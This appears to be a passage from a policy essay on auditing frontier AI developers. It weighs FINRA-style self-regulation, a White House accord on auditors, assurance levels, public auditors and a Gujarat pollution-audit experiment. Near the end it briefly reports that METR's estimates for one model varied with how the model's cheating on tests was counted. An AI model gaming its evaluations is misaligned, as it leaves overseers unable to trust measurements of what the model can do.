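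Supervision by the SEC would raise its own staffing problem. Kahn notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations, and Bloomberg reported that the administration planned to use it for AI too. The SEC has long experience judging whether FINRA is doing its job, but it would have to hire some of the same scarce experts, though far fewer of them, to judge the quality of an AI body's tests.

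### FINRA's record

FINRA collected $66 million in fines from its members in 2024, according to techtrenches.dev's *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a critical newsletter essay. But Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that the fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply.

The law professor Andrew Tuch read every FINRA disciplinary case from 2008 to 2013 and found that FINRA had sanctioned 18 investment bankers, none of them for advising on a public merger or a registered share offering. A count of penalties can't show how much misconduct went unpunished, but zero is surprisingly low for such a large business over six years that included a financial crisis.

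SLCG, a consulting firm, examined FINRA's newer power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". FINRA applied the label to no firms in the first year, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises firms involved in securities lawsuits, so it may gain from finding fault with FINRA.

Much of this criticism is that self-regulatory organisations are lenient towards large and powerful firms. That is a bad sign for AI, where all the members would be such firms. *Financial Crises Teach Us* (Steele, 2026) concludes from the history of financial regulation that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role in AI but can't replace public oversight.

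### Should the developers pay their own regulator?

The newsletter essay argues that Hassabis's plan would give developers influence over the body because they would pay for it, help write its first tests, and so affect the threshold that decides which models it reviews. Hassabis wants the body to create its own secret tests "eventually", but sets no date. Until then, developers would know roughly what the tests contained, an advantage similar to the one KPMG had to get through leaked inspection plans.

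FINRA's funding is also more secure than an AI body's would be. It received $958.8 million in regulatory revenue from member firms in 2024, enough to pay about 750 people at Anthropic's average cost per person. Thousands of firms share that bill, so no single firm can do much damage by withholding its fees. If six developers split an AI body's costs equally, each could threaten to withhold a sixth of its budget.

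They would have a strong motive to do so, because delaying an important model by a month could easily cost its developer more than the $46 million a year needed to pay 36 evaluators at Anthropic's average cost.

The essay proposes instead hiring the same engineers with public money and holding them to strict conflict-of-interest rules. It also calls for secret tests from the first day and a frontier threshold set by legislation or public rule-making. Its author, an engineer, would take such a job and thinks plenty of others would if the pay were high enough. That may be right, but legislators would have to approve the pay, and they have been willing to spend little so far, as the $10 million American centre shows.

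A compulsory levy would be a better compromise than voluntary contributions. Developers would still provide the money, but the law would set what they owed, so they could not pay less after a bad report. A levy did not protect the audit board from budget cuts under political pressure, though, and developers could lobby politicians to cut an AI body's budget too.

### Five questions from the Council on Foreign Relations

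Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, think a body based on FINRA could work if its founders get the details right. Vinh Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Elham Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at NIST. Their article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, raises five questions:

| Question | Difficulty | Proposed remedy |
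|---|---|---|
| Independence | Developers would pay their own evaluators, as bond issuers pay credit-rating agencies | Write the standards with money from outside the industry |
| National security | The body would know every developer's secrets, which would attract spies | Agree beforehand which findings will be public, confidential or classified |
| Legitimacy | Allies and the public may distrust an American industry body | Reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups |
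| Access and talent | Developers choose what evaluators see and employ many of the experts | Tie funding to access, and make evaluation a career |
| Measurement | There is no settled science of testing, and models keep changing | Certify processes and monitoring, and call early results provisional |

The most useful idea is to divide the work by who should pay for it. Neutral funders would pay for defining "safe" and "tested". The developers would pay for shared testing software through an engineering group such as MLCommons. Institutions with a record of public service would run the evaluations, for example the research organisation RAND together with the civil-liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology.

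Writing standards takes far fewer people and computers than testing models, so a modest public grant might cover it. But neutral money could be hard to find outside government. Nguyen and colleagues want no money generated by an AI company to influence the standards. A strict reading of that condition might exclude even Coefficient Giving, because its donors have stakes in Anthropic. The article also leaves unclear who would pay for the evaluations, which would probably cost much more than the standards.

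The second proposal is to put several years of funding and access to models, including models used only inside a company, into the same agreement, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw the money or the access. This would fix one of METR's main weaknesses at Anthropic, where METR has worried that it could lose future access if it is critical. The agreement would work only if there were a penalty for breaking it. For example, a developer that ended access early could still owe the money for the remaining years.

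To make evaluation a career, Nguyen and colleagues suggest scholarships for students who promise to work as evaluators for a time. Intelligence agencies have used such scholarships to compete with private salaries. Nguyen and colleagues also want stable jobs and conflict-of-interest rules, so that evaluators don't treat the work as a "waystation" to a job at a developer. In the meantime, developers could lend engineers to build the shared software.

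The credit-rating and patent studies found leniency towards possible future employers, which supports this aim because a stable job makes such employers less tempting. But the scholarships would produce no graduates for several years, so the body's first evaluators would still have to come from the existing pool of experts.

### The White House Accord's deadlines

While the plan for a FINRA-like body stalled, the developers promised to hire auditors of their own. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. The accord had no dates until a meeting in December, when the companies agreed to the following:

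| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say which technical safety controls it will introduce, and when |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board check whether it is complying |

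The White House published these dates on 3 December, which left the companies four weeks to hire an auditor. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They may also start before the companies have written the control standards, in which case they would at first have few agreed standards to check against.

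How much the accord strains the pool of auditors depends on how thorough the audits are. The existing auditors could probably handle one narrow review of each of the six companies. METR's study of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, so six studies of that size would take 168, less than a year's work for four people. Six reviews as large as INPO's inspection of a nuclear site would need 13 to 16 people. Continuous oversight by a team of six at each company would take 36 people, more than METR employs.

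The short deadline and the word "hire" both favour commercial firms. METR refuses payment from AI companies, although an unpaid agreement might count as hiring. Large consultancies can sign a contract quickly and have plenty of staff, and Accenture is already one of Anthropic's evaluators. Schons and colleagues' study of consultancies suggests that some of them employ capable machine-learning researchers, but very few for their size. A developer would need to ask which people would do the work, since it could infer little about them from the firm's reputation.

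Consultancies also help clients adopt AI models. A firm that earns more from installing a developer's products than from auditing the developer has a reason to keep it happy, even if the firm's audit team never discusses other contracts. Accounting firms had the same conflict before Enron collapsed, because they sold consulting services to the companies they audited.

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses technology companies and sells accredited AI audits. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai 2026), she asks who audits the AI auditors. Schellman would benefit if the government required accreditation, but the question is still a good one, because the companies can each choose their own auditor and the published deadlines don't require anybody to check the auditor's skill or independence.

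### What makes an auditor independent

*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for auditors who are free from commercial and political influence. Standard contract terms would stop a company from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods would apply to people moving between auditors and AI companies. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American audit board, could withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work. The government would have final approval over this body's standards.

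The paper also proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much an audit can establish. At the lowest level, which is the best that AI audits reach today, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information and examine the whole company. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody knows how to do this yet. If the companies published the level of each audit under the accord, readers could tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

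Where no single organisation has all the necessary expertise, the paper recommends subcontracting or forming a consortium. A consultancy could supply project managers and security staff, while a small non-profit supplied people who understand model training. This makes better use of the few available experts without weakening any member's conflict-of-interest rules, but it does not increase their number. Someone who left the developer last month would still have to wait out a cooling-off period, whichever member employed them.

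Employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce contributed to the paper, and all three organizations might get more work if developers adopted its proposals. These contributors know the practical difficulties of auditing better than most people, but their enthusiasm for outside audits is weak evidence that governments should leave the work to private evaluators.

### When the government does the auditing

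In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing systems, mostly American. The systems ranged from the certification of aircraft and medical software to the audit of companies' annual reports. For each, they asked who designed the audit, who collected the evidence and who judged it.

Public bodies did more of this work when an industry had few firms and high "criticality", which the study defines as a combination of how badly outsiders could be hurt, how uncertain the risks are, how sensitive the information is, and how much it costs to check a company's claims. In aviation, public bodies were heavily involved at all three stages. For radio equipment, private firms collected and judged the security evidence, and the government assessed only those firms.

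Frontier AI has few developers and scores high on all four measures. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Under public supervision, private auditors could examine a company's management and security and run tests that need only the model's answers. They suggest paying for this with both public money and industry fees.

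The study describes who does the auditing but doesn't assess how well they do it, and its nine cases can't show that high criticality causes governments to take over. Its measure can also overstate the depth of public involvement. For example, the FAA had a formal role at every stage of the 737 MAX's certification but delegated most of the tasks to Boeing.

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public auditor for a place as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees. The British institute has about 250, but the American centre and the European safety unit are far smaller. If they can't grow quickly, private auditors will have to do some of the critical tests, and who chooses and pays those auditors will matter a great deal.

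### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on that point comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that requires many polluting plants to choose and pay their own outside auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system.

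The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for the new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The plant could not choose its auditor, because the researchers assigned one at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of a payment from the plant.
- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and measured the same pollution again.
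- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors were making up acceptable results rather than just measuring badly.

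The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The plants reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came largely from the incentives rather than from finding better auditors.

This is encouraging for a new AI overseer, which can change how it pays and assigns auditors much faster than it can train new ones. But the researchers introduced the main changes together, so the experiment can't show how well central payment would have worked if plants had still chosen their auditors, or if nobody had repeated the measurements. That makes it weak support for a plan like Hassabis's, which would pool the developers' money but has no similar system of rechecks.

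### What works with only a few auditors

The overseer could collect a levy from the developers and pay each auditor a fixed fee, whatever the auditor found. Central payment would work as well as it did in Gujarat even if only three organisations in the world could audit a frontier developer, because it doesn't depend on the number of auditors.

Random assignment would be less effective with only three auditors. Each developer would have a one-in-three chance of guessing its next auditor, and a conflict of interest could reduce the choice to two. But much of the benefit comes from preventing the developer from choosing its auditor, and this would remain true even with a single auditor. An auditor has less reason to please a developer that can't dismiss it. The overseer would also have to stop auditors from selling other services to the developers, or a developer could reward a lenient auditor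 with a consulting contract.

Having a second team repeat a fifth of the work of 36 evaluators would require about seven more people, or 43 in all. The hypothetical overseer with strict conflict rules had only 39 recruits. It could ask a public body such as the British institute to repeat a few important tests, or it could recheck less than a fifth of the work and not tell auditors which tests it would choose.

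Paying auditors for accuracy would be hardest. A second engineer can check a chimney's particulate emissions by measuring them again. But METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted the model's cheating, and repeating the measurement could not show which figure was right. A recheck could still catch an auditor who ran a test badly or misreported a score. Catching a lenient judgement about whether a model is safe to release would require a second team to read the same evidence and write down its own view before seeing the first team's.
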